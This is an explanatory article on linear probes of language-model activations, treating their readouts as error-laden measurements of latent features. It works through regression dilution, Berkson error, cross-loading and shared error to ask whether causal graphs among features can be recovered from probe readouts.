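# Linear probes as noisy measurements of features, and whether causal graphs among the features can be recovered

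## Concepts, activations, linear probes and causal graphs

A linear probe is a simple statistical model that predicts a property of an input, such as whether a sentence has positive sentiment, from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network carries and where. A probe returns one number per input, so several probes produce a table with a row for each input and a column for each property. Some researchers treat the columns as the properties themselves and infer from the table how the properties relate, for instance whether one influences another or both depend on a third. If the probes measure the properties with error, the relations among the columns may differ from the relations among the properties.

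### Activations and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token. The vector at one layer and one token position is an *activation*. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers. The individual numbers seldom mean anything by themselves. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single neurons tend to respond to several different kinds of thing.

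A *concept* is a property that a person can name and label, such as past tense or positive sentiment. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that networks encode concepts as directions in the space of activations. An early hint came from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" gives roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman", which looks like a direction for gender. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the idea as a sum, $h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$, where $h$ is the activation and each $c_i$ is the vector for one concept. If sentiment works this way, the activation for a sentence contains some multiple of a fixed sentiment vector. That multiple is the *latent feature*, which is the value of the concept as the network represents it and cannot be observed directly.

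*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some place the numbers they add on a spiral. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for every claim.

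*The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) formalizes the hypothesis using pairs that differ in a single concept. It connects two uses of a direction, measuring the concept with a linear probe and changing it by altering the activation. According to Lee and colleagues, the proofs in this line of work cover only a network's last layer, while experiments usually find that probes do best in the middle layers. The theory therefore gives little support for most of the probes that people fit, and why the middle layers do best is still an open problem.

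### Fitting and reading a probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant: $r = w \cdot h + b$. The result $r$ is the *readout*. Many researchers also pass it through a logistic function, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1 so that it resembles a probability.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, fitted such a probe for ambition. They had a language model write pairs of short texts with the same sentence structure, one expressing ambition and one not. A second prompted model labelled every text, and they kept only the pairs whose two labels differed, which left 11,854 examples. They ran these through Llama-3-8B and recorded the activation at the last token, which can depend on the whole text. They trained the probe to predict the labels on 70 per cent of the examples, then tested it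 on held-out examples, counting an output above 0.5 as "ambition present". Accuracy was well above chance at every layer except the first, where the last token's activation does not yet contain information about the rest of the text.

Several probes can read the same activation. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, built a dataset of artificial sentences labelled for tense, sentiment, voice and subject area. For example, "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is labelled past and negative. Suppose a network turned this sentence into an activation of only three numbers, (1.5, −2.0, 0.5). A past-tense probe with weights (1.0, 0.2, 0) and no constant returns 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, or 0.75 after the logistic function. A positive-sentiment probe with weights (0, 1.0, 0.4) returns −2.0 + 0.2 = −1.8, or 0.14. Both readouts agree with the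 labels, but both probes put some weight on the second number. If only that number rose, to −1.0, the sentiment readout would rise to −0.8 and the tense readout to 1.3, even if the tense stayed the same.

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that produces readouts without any labels. It is trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), an encoder turns the activation $x$ into a long list $z$ of coefficients, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total size of the coefficients. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of $z$ is its readout for that input. If the dictionary held the directions (0.6, −0.8, 0) and (0, 0,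 1), an SAE could rebuild the dragon sentence's activation exactly, with coefficients 2.5 and 0.5. The first direction combines numbers that the two probes weigh separately, and someone would have to read the texts that activate it to decide what to call it. A probe, by contrast, is trained to find a direction for a concept chosen in advance. For such concepts, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that supervised methods often do better.

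### Two true values

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who introduced an early form of the method in 2016, compared probes to thermometers. A thermometer measures temperature, but a probe might measure either the label of the text, meaning whether the sentence really is positive, or the latent feature, meaning how positive the sentence is as the network represents it. For example, a careful person would label a sarcastic review that opens with "Great, late again" as negative, but a weak network may represent it as positive. A high positive score from the probe would then be the wrong label for the text but an accurate measurement of the latent feature.

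Lee and colleagues recount a real example from the board game Othello. Neel Nanda and co-workers probed a small model, trained on game records, for the colour of the piece on each square. Probes for black against white were only 62–75 per cent accurate, but accuracy reached 99 per cent when the labels changed to "mine" against "yours", from the viewpoint of the player to move. The black and white labels described the board correctly, but the network did not encode them linearly. A square is black if it is "mine" with black to move or "yours" with white to move, and no weighted sum can express that either-or condition. The first probes measured colour poorly, mostly because the experimenters had picked the wrong variable.

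The recorded label can itself be wrong about the text. Abdelwahab and colleagues refined their automatic labeller until it agreed with human labels more than 90 per cent of the time, on at least 360 examples. That is a decent standard, but it allows several wrong labels in every hundred, and a probe that reproduced every label would also reproduce any errors.

A probe can also match the labels without detecting anything the network computed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a 2019 essay by John Hewitt, gives the example of a camera. An engineer can train a classifier to recognise objects in its pictures, but nobody concludes that the camera has learned to recognise them. In Hewitt's experiments, a non-linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.0 per cent accuracy from one layer of ELMo, an early language model, and 97.1 per cent from a baseline with random, untrained processing.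 The probe had enough capacity to memorise which words are nouns. Linear probes have less capacity to do this, which is a large part of their appeal. Even when a probe does detect something the network computed, the network may not use it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that removing the components behind a probe's score barely changed the model's output.

### Causal graphs and how a test removes an edge

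A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. An effect is direct if it does not pass through any other variable in the diagram, so adding a variable can turn one arrow into two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. An arrow means that setting the first variable from outside can change the second when the other variables are held at suitable values. Leaving out an arrow amounts to claiming that the first variable has no direct effect on the second.

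Imagine a collection of product reviews with labels for three concepts: late delivery, dissatisfaction and a request for a refund. All three tend to occur together. One explanation is a *chain*, in which lateness makes customers dissatisfied and dissatisfied customers want their money back:

late delivery → dissatisfaction → refund request

Another is a *common cause*. Customers who dislike the product look for further grievances, so they bring up a slow delivery that others would have let pass, and they also ask for a refund:

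late delivery ← dissatisfaction → refund request

In the chain, faster deliveries would reduce refund requests. With a common cause they would make no difference.

The two graphs nevertheless imply the same *conditional independence*. Among reviews with the same level of dissatisfaction, knowing whether the delivery was late doesn't help predict whether the customer wants a refund. In *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, Ni (2026) finds that with linear equations and Gaussian noise, the chain, the reversed chain and the common cause can produce exactly the same data. Distinguishing them takes an intervention or an extra assumption, for example about the shape of the noise, rather than a larger sample. Only a *collider*, where two arrows meet at the middle variable, implies a different pattern, in which the outer variables are independent but become dependent once the analyst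 holds the middle one fixed.

*Causal discovery* means inferring the graph from data, and the PC algorithm is the textbook method. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) describes its steps. The algorithm starts with an edge between every pair of variables. It deletes an edge if it finds a set of other variables that makes the pair independent when conditioned on. It then orients the colliders and any other edges whose directions follow from them, and leaves the rest undirected.

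For continuous data, the usual *conditional independence test* uses the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two variables after subtracting what a third predicts linearly. Suppose scores for late delivery correlate at 0.6 with scores for dissatisfaction, which correlate at 0.5 with scores for refund requests. Under either graph above, late delivery and refund requests then correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Their partial correlation given dissatisfaction is zero, because its numerator is 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5. In a sample of 1,000 reviews, it might be 0.02 instead. Fisher's Z test transforms this value and multiplies it by the square root of the sample size minus the number of variables held fixed minus three, here √996. The result is about 0.63, well below the conventional threshold of 1.96, so the algorithm deletes the edge between late delivery and refund requests.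 In a sample of 20,000, the same 0.02 would give 2.8, and the edge would stay. With enough data, the test keeps an edge for any nonzero partial correlation, however small and whatever produced it.

These deletions reveal causal structure only under certain assumptions. The assumptions Averin and colleagues list include that the data contain every common cause of the measured variables and that no two effects happen to cancel out.

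### Three graphs among features

"The causal graph among the features" can refer to three different objects, and the literature does not always make clear which one it means.

The *world graph* connects concepts in the process that produced the text. In the reviews, it concerns couriers and customers. It would be the same if no neural network existed. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) builds a framework around this graph. Jin and Rinard trained a language model with 350 million parameters on a million descriptions of a robot moving on an 8-by-8 grid. Each description gives the starting grid, the final grid and a program of six to ten actions, such as moving forward or turning right. The grids in between never appear in the text, but they help explain it. For example, if the robot is one step short of its final square with one action left, that action is probably a move. Jin and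 Rinard treat these hidden grids as latent variables in a causal model of the data, and use probes to test whether the language model represents them.

They also trained probes on labels from an alternative world in which the turning and moving commands had swapped meanings, and subtracted those probes' accuracy from that of the original probes to discount what a probe learns by itself. The difference was positive for every type of probe by the end of training. Raw accuracy alone could be misleading. For states reached after six to ten actions, which the training texts sometimes show as final grids, a probe with one hidden layer scored about 48 per cent, about 12 points above its accuracy for the alternative world. For states reached after fewer or more actions, it scored about 52 per cent, but this was only 4 points above its accuracy for the alternative world. The experiment is good evidence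 that a network can pick up variables of the world graph, but it does not recover any arrows, since the experimenters already knew the rules of the grid world they had written.

Jin and Rinard also show why the two true values can differ even in such a clean setting: different rules can generate identical text. In their example, the command to put down a marker could send the robot to a random square, as long as the next command brought it back and placed the marker. This would change the hidden grid after the first command without changing the text. A network trained on that text alone could represent either grid, but the experimenter's label records only one.

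The *network graph* shows which parts of the network are computed from which others. Sharkey and colleagues describe a common practice of treating activations as nodes and the weights between them as edges, then searching for the part of the graph that matters to a given task. Researchers establish these edges by changing something inside the network and observing the effects downstream. The edges follow the order of computation, so two concepts that probes read from the same activation cannot have an edge between them, because the network computes that whole vector at once from the layers below.

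The *readout graph* is the graph that an algorithm such as PC returns when run on the columns of readouts. It summarises which readouts are independent given which others.

Even without measurement error, the causal graph among concepts in the world can differ from the one among features in the network. For example, dissatisfaction may well cause customers to request refunds, while the network detects dissatisfaction from the word "disappointed" and the request from the word "refund", in parallel, without deriving either from the other.

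Error in the readouts adds a separate problem. The PC algorithm deleted the edge between late delivery and refund requests because it could hold dissatisfaction fixed. An analyst with probes can hold only the dissatisfaction *readout* fixed, and two reviews with the same readout may differ in how dissatisfied the customer was, or in how dissatisfied the network represents the customer to be. So the readout graph need not equal either the world graph or the network graph. The questions are how much it can differ from each, and what one would have to know about the errors, or do to the network, to recover them.

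## How error in a measured variable biases slopes and correlations

Psychologists and epidemiologists worked out the basic consequences of measurement error long before linear probes existed. Their results apply to any imperfect measurement, whether of blood pressure or of the dissatisfaction in a product review. Below, $x$ is the true value of a variable, $x^*$ is its measurement, and $y$ is an outcome that depends on $x$. In the reviews, $x$ could be how dissatisfied the customer is and $y$ how strongly the review asks for a refund. The true value can be either a property of the text or a latent feature in the network. The algebra is the same for both, but the measurement errors differ, so an analyst has to choose one.

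### Regression dilution

The simplest kind of error is *classical error*:

$$x^* = x + u,$$

where $u$ averages zero and is independent of $x$. The measurement then varies more than the truth, since its variance is $\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{Var}(u)$. *Reliability* is the share of this variance that comes from the true value:

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{Var}(u)}.$$

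If the true values have variance 1 and the errors have variance 0.25, the reliability is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

Suppose that $y = \beta x + e$, where the noise $e$ is independent of both $x$ and $u$. The least-squares slope of $y$ on $x^*$ is their covariance divided by the variance of $x^*$. The error $u$ has nothing to do with $y$, so it leaves the covariance at $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$. It does increase the variance in the denominator. The slope is therefore

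$$\frac{\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{Var}(u)} = \lambda\beta.$$

With a reliability of 0.8, a true slope of 1 comes out as 0.8. The National Cancer Institute's *Measurement Error*, a primer for nutrition researchers, gives the same derivation. Statisticians call this shrinkage *regression dilution* or *attenuation*. On a scatter plot, the error spreads the points sideways without moving them up or down, which makes the best-fitting line flatter.

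More data doesn't reduce this bias, because $\lambda$ doesn't depend on the sample size. A larger sample brings the estimate closer to $\lambda\beta$, not $\beta$, and narrows the confidence interval around it. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, checked the formula on simulated data with a true slope of 2. When the errors varied as much as the true values, the estimated slope was half the true slope, as predicted.

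Reliability also depends on the population, even when the instrument stays the same. The measurement with error variance 0.25 has a reliability of 0.8 when the true values have a variance of 1, but only 0.5 in a population where their variance is 0.25. For this reason, the National Cancer Institute warns against applying a correction from one study to another.

Noise in the outcome makes the estimated slope less precise but adds no bias. If the analyst records $y^* = y + v$, with $v$ independent of everything else, neither the covariance with $x^*$ nor the variance of $x^*$ changes. Least squares divides by the variance of the predictor only, so when both variables are noisy, the bias depends on which one the analyst chooses as the predictor.

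The errors must be independent of everything else, including each other, because correlated errors $u$ and $v$ add their covariance to the numerator of the slope. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are unrelated, each with variance 1, and each is measured with an error variance of 0.25. If the two errors have a covariance of 0.15, the slope is 0.15/1.25 = 0.12 rather than zero. A typical source of correlated errors is a single questionnaire on which people report both their exposure and their health (*Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, 2026).

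### Correlations

A correlation divides the covariance by the standard deviations of both variables, so independent noise in either one lowers it:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\lambda_x \lambda_y}.$$

If two variables have a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, their measured correlation is 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.38. Even a perfect correlation between them would be measured as only 0.63. Measurement error can also reverse a ranking, since a second pair with a true correlation of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.9 each would have a measured correlation of 0.45 and look more closely related than the first.

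Charles Spearman published this result, the oldest in the field, in "The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things" (1904), along with a way to invert the formula to estimate the true correlation. The PMC Lab, a personality research group, credits the paper with introducing the concept of reliability. The result soon appeared in textbooks such as Udny Yule's *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, which derives the shortfall in the observed correlation and adds that more observations alone will not reduce it. The standard modern textbooks are Wayne Fuller's *Measurement Error Models* (1987) and a volume on non-linear models by Raymond Carroll and co-authors (2006).

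### Error in one predictor biases the slope of another

A researcher who finds a relation in a regression with one noisy predictor can argue that the true relation is stronger, but that argument fails when the regression includes a second predictor.

Return to the reviews and let refund requests $y$ depend only on dissatisfaction $x_1$, with a slope of 1. Late delivery $x_2$ has no effect of its own, but it correlates at 0.6 with dissatisfaction. Both variables have variance 1. The analyst measures lateness exactly and dissatisfaction with an error variance of 0.25, then regresses $y$ on both. Solving the two least-squares equations gives

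$$b_1 = \frac{1 - 0.6^2}{1.25 - 0.6^2} = \frac{0.64}{0.89} \approx 0.72, \qquad b_2 = \frac{1.25 \times 0.6 - 0.6}{1.25 - 0.6^2} = \frac{0.15}{0.89} \approx 0.17.$$

With perfect measurements, the answers would be 1 and 0. Lateness now appears to increase refund requests among equally dissatisfied customers, which it doesn't.

Suppose two reviews have the same dissatisfaction *score*, but only one concerns a late delivery. Because the score is noisy and late deliveries go with dissatisfaction, the customer with the late delivery is probably more dissatisfied. Lateness therefore helps predict the refund request, because it carries information about dissatisfaction that the score lacks. Without a control for dissatisfaction, lateness would have a slope of 0.6. Controlling for the noisy score reduces this by 72 per cent, to about 0.17.

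The first slope also falls further than the reliability of 0.8 would suggest. Lateness accounts for 36 per cent of the variance in dissatisfaction, which leaves 0.64 against the same error variance of 0.25. The slope therefore shrinks to 0.64/0.89, or 0.72, of its true value. A given amount of noise shrinks the slope more when the predictors are more closely correlated.

For any number of predictors, the National Cancer Institute writes the biased slopes as a matrix times the true ones, $\beta^* = \Lambda\beta$, with $\Lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(X+e)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X)$. The diagonal entries shrink each slope. The off-diagonal entries, which epidemiologists call *contamination factors*, add part of one variable's effect to another variable's slope. In the reviews, the contamination factor from dissatisfaction to lateness is 0.17. Contamination can reverse a slope's sign. If lateness reduced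 refund requests with a true slope of −0.1, the regression would return about +0.07.

Correlated measurement errors also bias slopes. *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression* (Brunner and Austin, 2009) derives a general formula for the false slope given to an irrelevant predictor. That slope is zero only if its two sources of bias, the correlation between the predictors' true values and the correlation between their errors, cancel or are both absent. Suppose two predictors are uncorrelated and only the first affects $y$, again with a slope of 1. If both measurements have an error variance of 0.25 and the errors have a covariance of 0.15, the second predictor gets a slope of about −0.10. Its measurement contains part of the first one's error, and least squares gives it a negative weight to subtract that part.

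A false slope is more likely to be statistically significant in a larger sample. If the refund requests in the first example also contain noise of variance 1, the expected test statistic for lateness is about 1.3 with 100 reviews and 4.1 with 1,000. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96. Brunner and Austin prove that the false positive rate approaches 100 per cent as the sample grows, whatever the distribution of the variables. They also simulated 75 million datasets and found unacceptably high false positive rates at moderate sample sizes, even with small measurement errors.

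*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which increase on hot days. Across 120 simulated days, sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature brought the partial correlation to −0.02, but controlling instead for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, left it at 0.33. Over 10,000 repetitions, controlling for the ratings failed to remove the spurious relation 92 per cent of the time. The PC algorithm uses the same kind of partial correlation to determine whether to delete an edge.

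Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) show in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* that a less reliable control variable always leaves a larger spurious correlation if the reliability of the predictor of interest stays fixed. Westfall and Yarkoni found that false positives were most frequent at moderate reliability, roughly 0.3 to 0.7, because they made the two predictors equally reliable. At the lowest reliabilities, the predictor of interest was therefore also too noisy to correlate with anything. Zoh and colleagues' derivation is persuasive, and it means that improving the measurement of the control variable alone reduces the spurious correlation.

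Brunner and Austin trace the warning about partial correlations to Samuel Stouffer in 1936 and Ronald Fisher in 1938, and credit William Cochran's 1968 review with clarifying the case of multiple regression. The problem became a political matter around 1970. Early analyses of Head Start, an American preschool programme, suggested that children in its summer-only version did worse on a test than children who had not attended, even after controlling for socioeconomic status. Donald Campbell and Albert Erlebacher objected that the measure of socioeconomic status contained error, so the control was only partial. Later analyses that modelled the error ruled out harm but disagreed on whether there was evidence of a benefit.

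### Concepts that are either present or absent

Many concepts are binary, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Error in a binary variable is called *misclassification*. Any error is negative when the true value is 1 and positive when it is 0, so the error depends on the true value and cannot be classical.

A binary measurement's *sensitivity* is the share of cases with the concept that it labels positive, and its *specificity* is the share of cases without the concept that it labels negative. Suppose both are 0.9, and the errors carry no information about $y$ beyond what the concept itself carries. The slope on a binary predictor is the difference in average $y$ between the two groups. Misclassification mixes the groups, and the amount of mixing depends on how common the concept is.

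Suppose 500 of 1,000 reviews have the concept. The measurement marks 450 of those 500, along with 50 reviews that lack the concept. The concept is then present in 90 per cent of the 500 marked reviews and 10 per cent of the 500 unmarked ones. The difference in $y$ between the marked and unmarked groups is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80 of the true difference.

If only 50 of the 1,000 reviews have the concept, the measurement marks 45 of them and 95 others. About 32 per cent of the marked reviews then have the concept, compared with 0.6 per cent of the unmarked ones, and the slope falls to about 0.32 of its true value. If 1 per cent of the reviews had the concept, the slope would fall to about 0.08 of its true value. The measurement is 90 per cent accurate in all three cases, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to the bias.

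Misclassifying the *outcome* also biases the slope, whereas adding independent noise to a continuous outcome does not. If $y$ is binary and its measurement has the same sensitivity and specificity for every value of the predictor, the slope is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.8 here regardless of how rare the outcome is.

### Berkson error

Sometimes the truth varies around the measurement. An example in McGill University's *Highlights / Key Concepts in NKNW4 Chapter 4* (1999), a set of course notes, is a thermostat. The experimenter sets it to 22 °C and writes down 22, but the actual temperature is a little higher or lower. This is *Berkson error*:

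$$x = x^* + v,$$

where $v$ averages zero and is independent of the measurement $x^*$, rather than of the truth. Here the truth varies more than the measurement. Substituting into the equation for the outcome gives $y = \beta x^* + (\beta v + e)$. The error joins the noise in the outcome, and because it is unrelated to $x^*$, the slope remains $\beta$.

The name comes from Joseph Berkson's 1950 paper "Are There Two Regressions?". Berkson showed that when an experimenter sets the predictor to chosen values, error in those values does not bias the fitted line. The National Cancer Institute adds two non-experimental cases, assigning every worker the average exposure of their group and using a score from a prediction equation.

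A good prediction has Berkson error because it is shrunk towards the mean. Take the measurement with reliability 0.8, centred on zero, and multiply every value by 0.8, which gives the best linear prediction of $x$ from $x^*$. The predictions have variance 0.64 × 1.25 = 0.8, less than the variance of $x$, which is 1, and they are uncorrelated with the remaining error. If the variables are Gaussian, they are also independent of it. The slope of $y$ on the predictions is 0.8/0.8 = 1, the true slope. In *Berkson Error*, Arslan (2026) describes discovering this by accident. A colleague asked why slopes on a set of synthetic correlations were 1 rather than attenuated, and simulations showed that the predicted values had Berkson error and needed no correction.

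The shrinkage does bias the slope if the predicted values are the outcome. A variable that raises $x$ by 1 raises the shrunken prediction by only 0.8. Ting describes the same compression in astronomy, where models that estimate the properties of stars from their light put high values too low and low values too high. Berkson error leaves the slope unbiased when the predicted values are the explanatory variable, but it weakens the correlation in either role. Shrinkage doesn't correct this, because multiplying a variable by 0.8 doesn't change its correlation with anything.

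According to *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (Boe, Shaw and colleagues, 2022), even the slope is unbiased only if the error carries no extra information about the outcome and is uncorrelated with the other predictors in the regression. In the reviews example, the second condition fails if the analyst replaces the dissatisfaction score with 0.8 times its value. This prediction ignores lateness, so its error still correlates with lateness. The slope on dissatisfaction improves from 0.72 to 0.90, but lateness keeps its false slope of 0.17. If the analyst instead predicts dissatisfaction as 0.72 times the score plus 0.17 times lateness, the regression returns the correct slopes of 1 for dissatisfaction and 0 for lateness.

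Any predictor in the equation that estimates the mismeasured variable also has to be in the equation for the outcome. Boe and colleagues estimated people's potassium intake from their own reports and other variables, including supplement use, then related the estimate to high blood pressure. With supplement use in both equations, a 20 per cent higher intake went with an odds ratio of 0.76. When they left supplement use out of the blood pressure equation, the ratio moved to 0.90 and was no longer statistically significant.

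### When the bias is towards zero

Random error in a predictor weakens the estimated relation on average if the model is linear, there is only one predictor and the error is classical. The estimate from a particular sample can still be too large by chance, and the direction of the bias can change if any of these assumptions fails. In *Random measurement error*, Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018) reviewed 565 articles from leading medical journals and found that the prevailing view was that random error can only weaken a relation, seldom with any analysis to support it.

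Error in a measured predictor can increase the slope if the error depends on the true value or on any error in the outcome. Suppose an instrument returns half the true value plus independent noise of variance 0.1, and the true values have variance 1. The slope is then 0.5/(0.25 + 0.1), or 1.43 times the true one, because halving the scale doubles the slope and the noise only partly offsets this. The correlation still falls, because the noise lowers it and the change of scale doesn't affect it.

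Brakenhoff and colleagues tested the assumption of a single predictor on records of 7,395 patients with vascular disease. They treated the recorded values as exact, added artificial noise, and measured how it changed the estimated effect of systolic blood pressure on heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Noise in systolic pressure alone weakened the estimated effect. Noise in diastolic pressure, a control variable, also weakened it, but noise in another control, the ankle–brachial index, which compares blood pressure in the ankle and the arm, strengthened it. Both controls had a negative relation with the outcome in the full model, but diastolic pressure correlated positively with systolic pressure and the index correlated negatively, so contamination from the two controls biased the estimate in opposite directions.

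In non-linear models, how much error biases a coefficient depends on the shape of the relation. Ting estimates that errors a tenth as large as the spread of the true values reduce a linear coefficient by 1 per cent, a quadratic one by about 4 per cent and a cubic one by about 8 per cent. Noise therefore makes a curve look straighter as well as flatter. For logistic regression, the National Cancer Institute considers the linear formulas a good approximation if the effect is modest and the outcome is rare.

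When a variable has more than two levels, misclassification can make a level appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose only severe dissatisfaction leads to refund requests, and a classifier records some severe cases as mild. The "mild" group then includes customers who request refunds, so mild dissatisfaction appears to have an effect too.

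## What kind of error a linear probe makes

Classical error shrinks a regression slope toward zero, while Berkson error can leave it unchanged, so an analyst needs to know which kind a probe makes. The kind of error depends on how the researcher fitted the probe, what else the activation contains, and whether the readout is the predictor or the outcome.

### Gain, cross-loading and shared error

If features are directions, an activation is a sum of feature vectors. Suppose a researcher cares about a few of the features and lists their values for one input as $z$. The activation is then

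$$h = Dz + e.$$

Each column of $D$ is the *encoding direction* of one feature, meaning the change in the activation when that feature rises by 1. The remainder $e$ contains all the other features and whatever else makes activations vary from text to text. It is noise only to the researcher, because a network usually computes the same activation each time it processes the same text. Averaging over repeated runs therefore does not reduce $e$.

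With the weights of each probe in a column of $W$, and leaving out constants, the readouts are

$$r = W^\top h = Mz + W^\top e, \qquad M = W^\top D.$$

For two probes this means

$$r_1 = M_{11}z_1 + M_{12}z_2 + w_1\cdot e, \qquad r_2 = M_{21}z_1 + M_{22}z_2 + w_2\cdot e.$$

The diagonal entries of $M$ are the *gains*, how much each readout rises when its own feature rises by 1. The off-diagonal entries are the *cross-loadings*, the effect of one feature on the other feature's readout. The last terms are errors, which usually correlate because both come from the same $e$. This correlation is called *shared error*. If the entries of $e$ are independent, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the two errors have covariance $\sigma^2\, w_1\cdot w_2$, which is zero only when the weight vectors are orthogonal. Independent classical errors are the special case in which the gains are 1 and the cross-loadings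 and shared error are zero, and the usual ways of fitting a probe don't guarantee any of these conditions.

In the dragon sentence example, the tense probe has weights (1.0, 0.2, 0) and the sentiment probe has weights (0, 1.0, 0.4). Suppose the network encodes past tense only in the first number and sentiment only in the second. Both gains are then 1. The tense readout has a cross-loading of 0.2 on sentiment, while the sentiment readout has none on tense. The two readouts also share error, because anything else that changes the second number changes both readouts.

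Cross-loading can make the readouts of two independent features correlate, even without noise. Suppose each feature has variance 1, each gain is 1, and each cross-loading is 0.2. Each readout then has variance 1 + 0.04, and their covariance is 0.2 + 0.2, so their correlation is 0.4/1.04, or 0.38. In a sample of 1,000 texts, Fisher's Z statistic would be about 12.8, against a threshold of 1.96. If one cross-loading were −0.2 instead, the two covariance terms would cancel and the readouts would be uncorrelated.

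### Least-squares probes make Berkson errors

A least-squares probe has the weights that minimise the average squared difference between the label $z$ and the readout $r$. At the minimum, the error $z - r$ is uncorrelated with every number in the activation, because otherwise a small change to that number's weight would reduce the average squared difference. The readout is a weighted sum of those numbers, so the error is uncorrelated with the readout too. This makes it Berkson error, at least in the weak sense that requires only zero correlation. The ratio $\mathrm{Var}(r)/\mathrm{Var}(z)$ is the probe's $R^2$, the share of the label's variance it explains. The error is measured against whatever the labels record. If a probe is fitted to properties of the text, its error is Berkson error about the text, and we can infer little from that about its error as a measure of the latent feature.

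The readout can therefore give an unbiased slope when used to predict an outcome outside the network, such as how much of an order the customer later sends back, no matter how poor the probe is. But the condition that Boe and colleagues set fails if the error carries extra information about the outcome. This can happen if customers also send things back because they arrived late, and the activation encodes lateness.

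Social scientists who use model predictions in regressions often start from the opposite assumption. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (Canen and Enamorado, 2026) treats the prediction as the true value plus noise, which in the simplest case attenuates the estimated effect. Correcting for this noise in a study of gendered language in German parliamentary speeches increased most of the estimated effects by 50 to 100 per cent. But the paper defines the true value as the model's average output for a given text, and the noise as variation from sources such as random steps and small changes in prompt wording. A fixed linear probe has no noise of this kind, because it returns the same number whenever it receives the same activation. The result is good evidence that some machine-made measures weaken estimated relations, but it doesn't apply to least-squares probes.

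### The same readout as an outcome

Now let the readout be the thing to explain. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, prove that the slope shrinks by exactly $R^2$. Their argument begins with texts that all have the same true value. The slope of $r$ on $z$ is $\mathrm{Cov}(r,z)/\mathrm{Var}(z)$. Since the error is uncorrelated with $r$, the covariance equals $\mathrm{Var}(r)$, and the slope is $R^2$. If the average activation changes linearly with the true value, then

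$$E(r \mid z) = \mu + R^2(z-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean.

Next, let $s$ be some outside variable, say the price of the product, and let $\theta$ be the slope of $z$ on $s$. The covariance of the readout with $s$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,s) = \mathrm{Cov}(z,s) + \mathrm{Cov}(r-z,\,s).$$

If price is related to the readout only through dissatisfaction, the second part equals $(R^2-1)\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,s)$. The sum is then $R^2\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,s)$, so the slope of the readout on price is $R^2\theta$. The condition on price matters a great deal for probes because an activation encodes many things at once. A product's price may well appear in the text, and then the readout can depend on it directly.

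Lee and Chen's remedy is a calibrated estimator, which minimises the same squared error but only among weights for which regressing the predictions on the true labels gives slope 1 and intercept 0. They give a closed formula for it, which for data centred on zero is the least-squares readout divided by $R^2$, and their simulations agree. With two predictors and little noise, least squares had a calibration slope of about 0.67, and calibration raised the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.37. With more noise, the slope was about 0.34, and calibration raised the error from about 1 to 3.

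Lee and Chen's second simulation is harder to interpret. The true slope on the outside variable was 0.5. Least squares gave slopes between 0.002 and 0.013, and the calibrated estimator averaged between 0.26 and 0.66, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.3. If the first simulation's values of $R^2$ applied, least squares should have given about 0.17 to 0.42. Its tiny slopes instead match what overfitting alone would produce if the predictors contained no information about the outcome, which appears to be how they generated the data. So we can learn little from this simulation about a probe that works, though the proof is sound without it.

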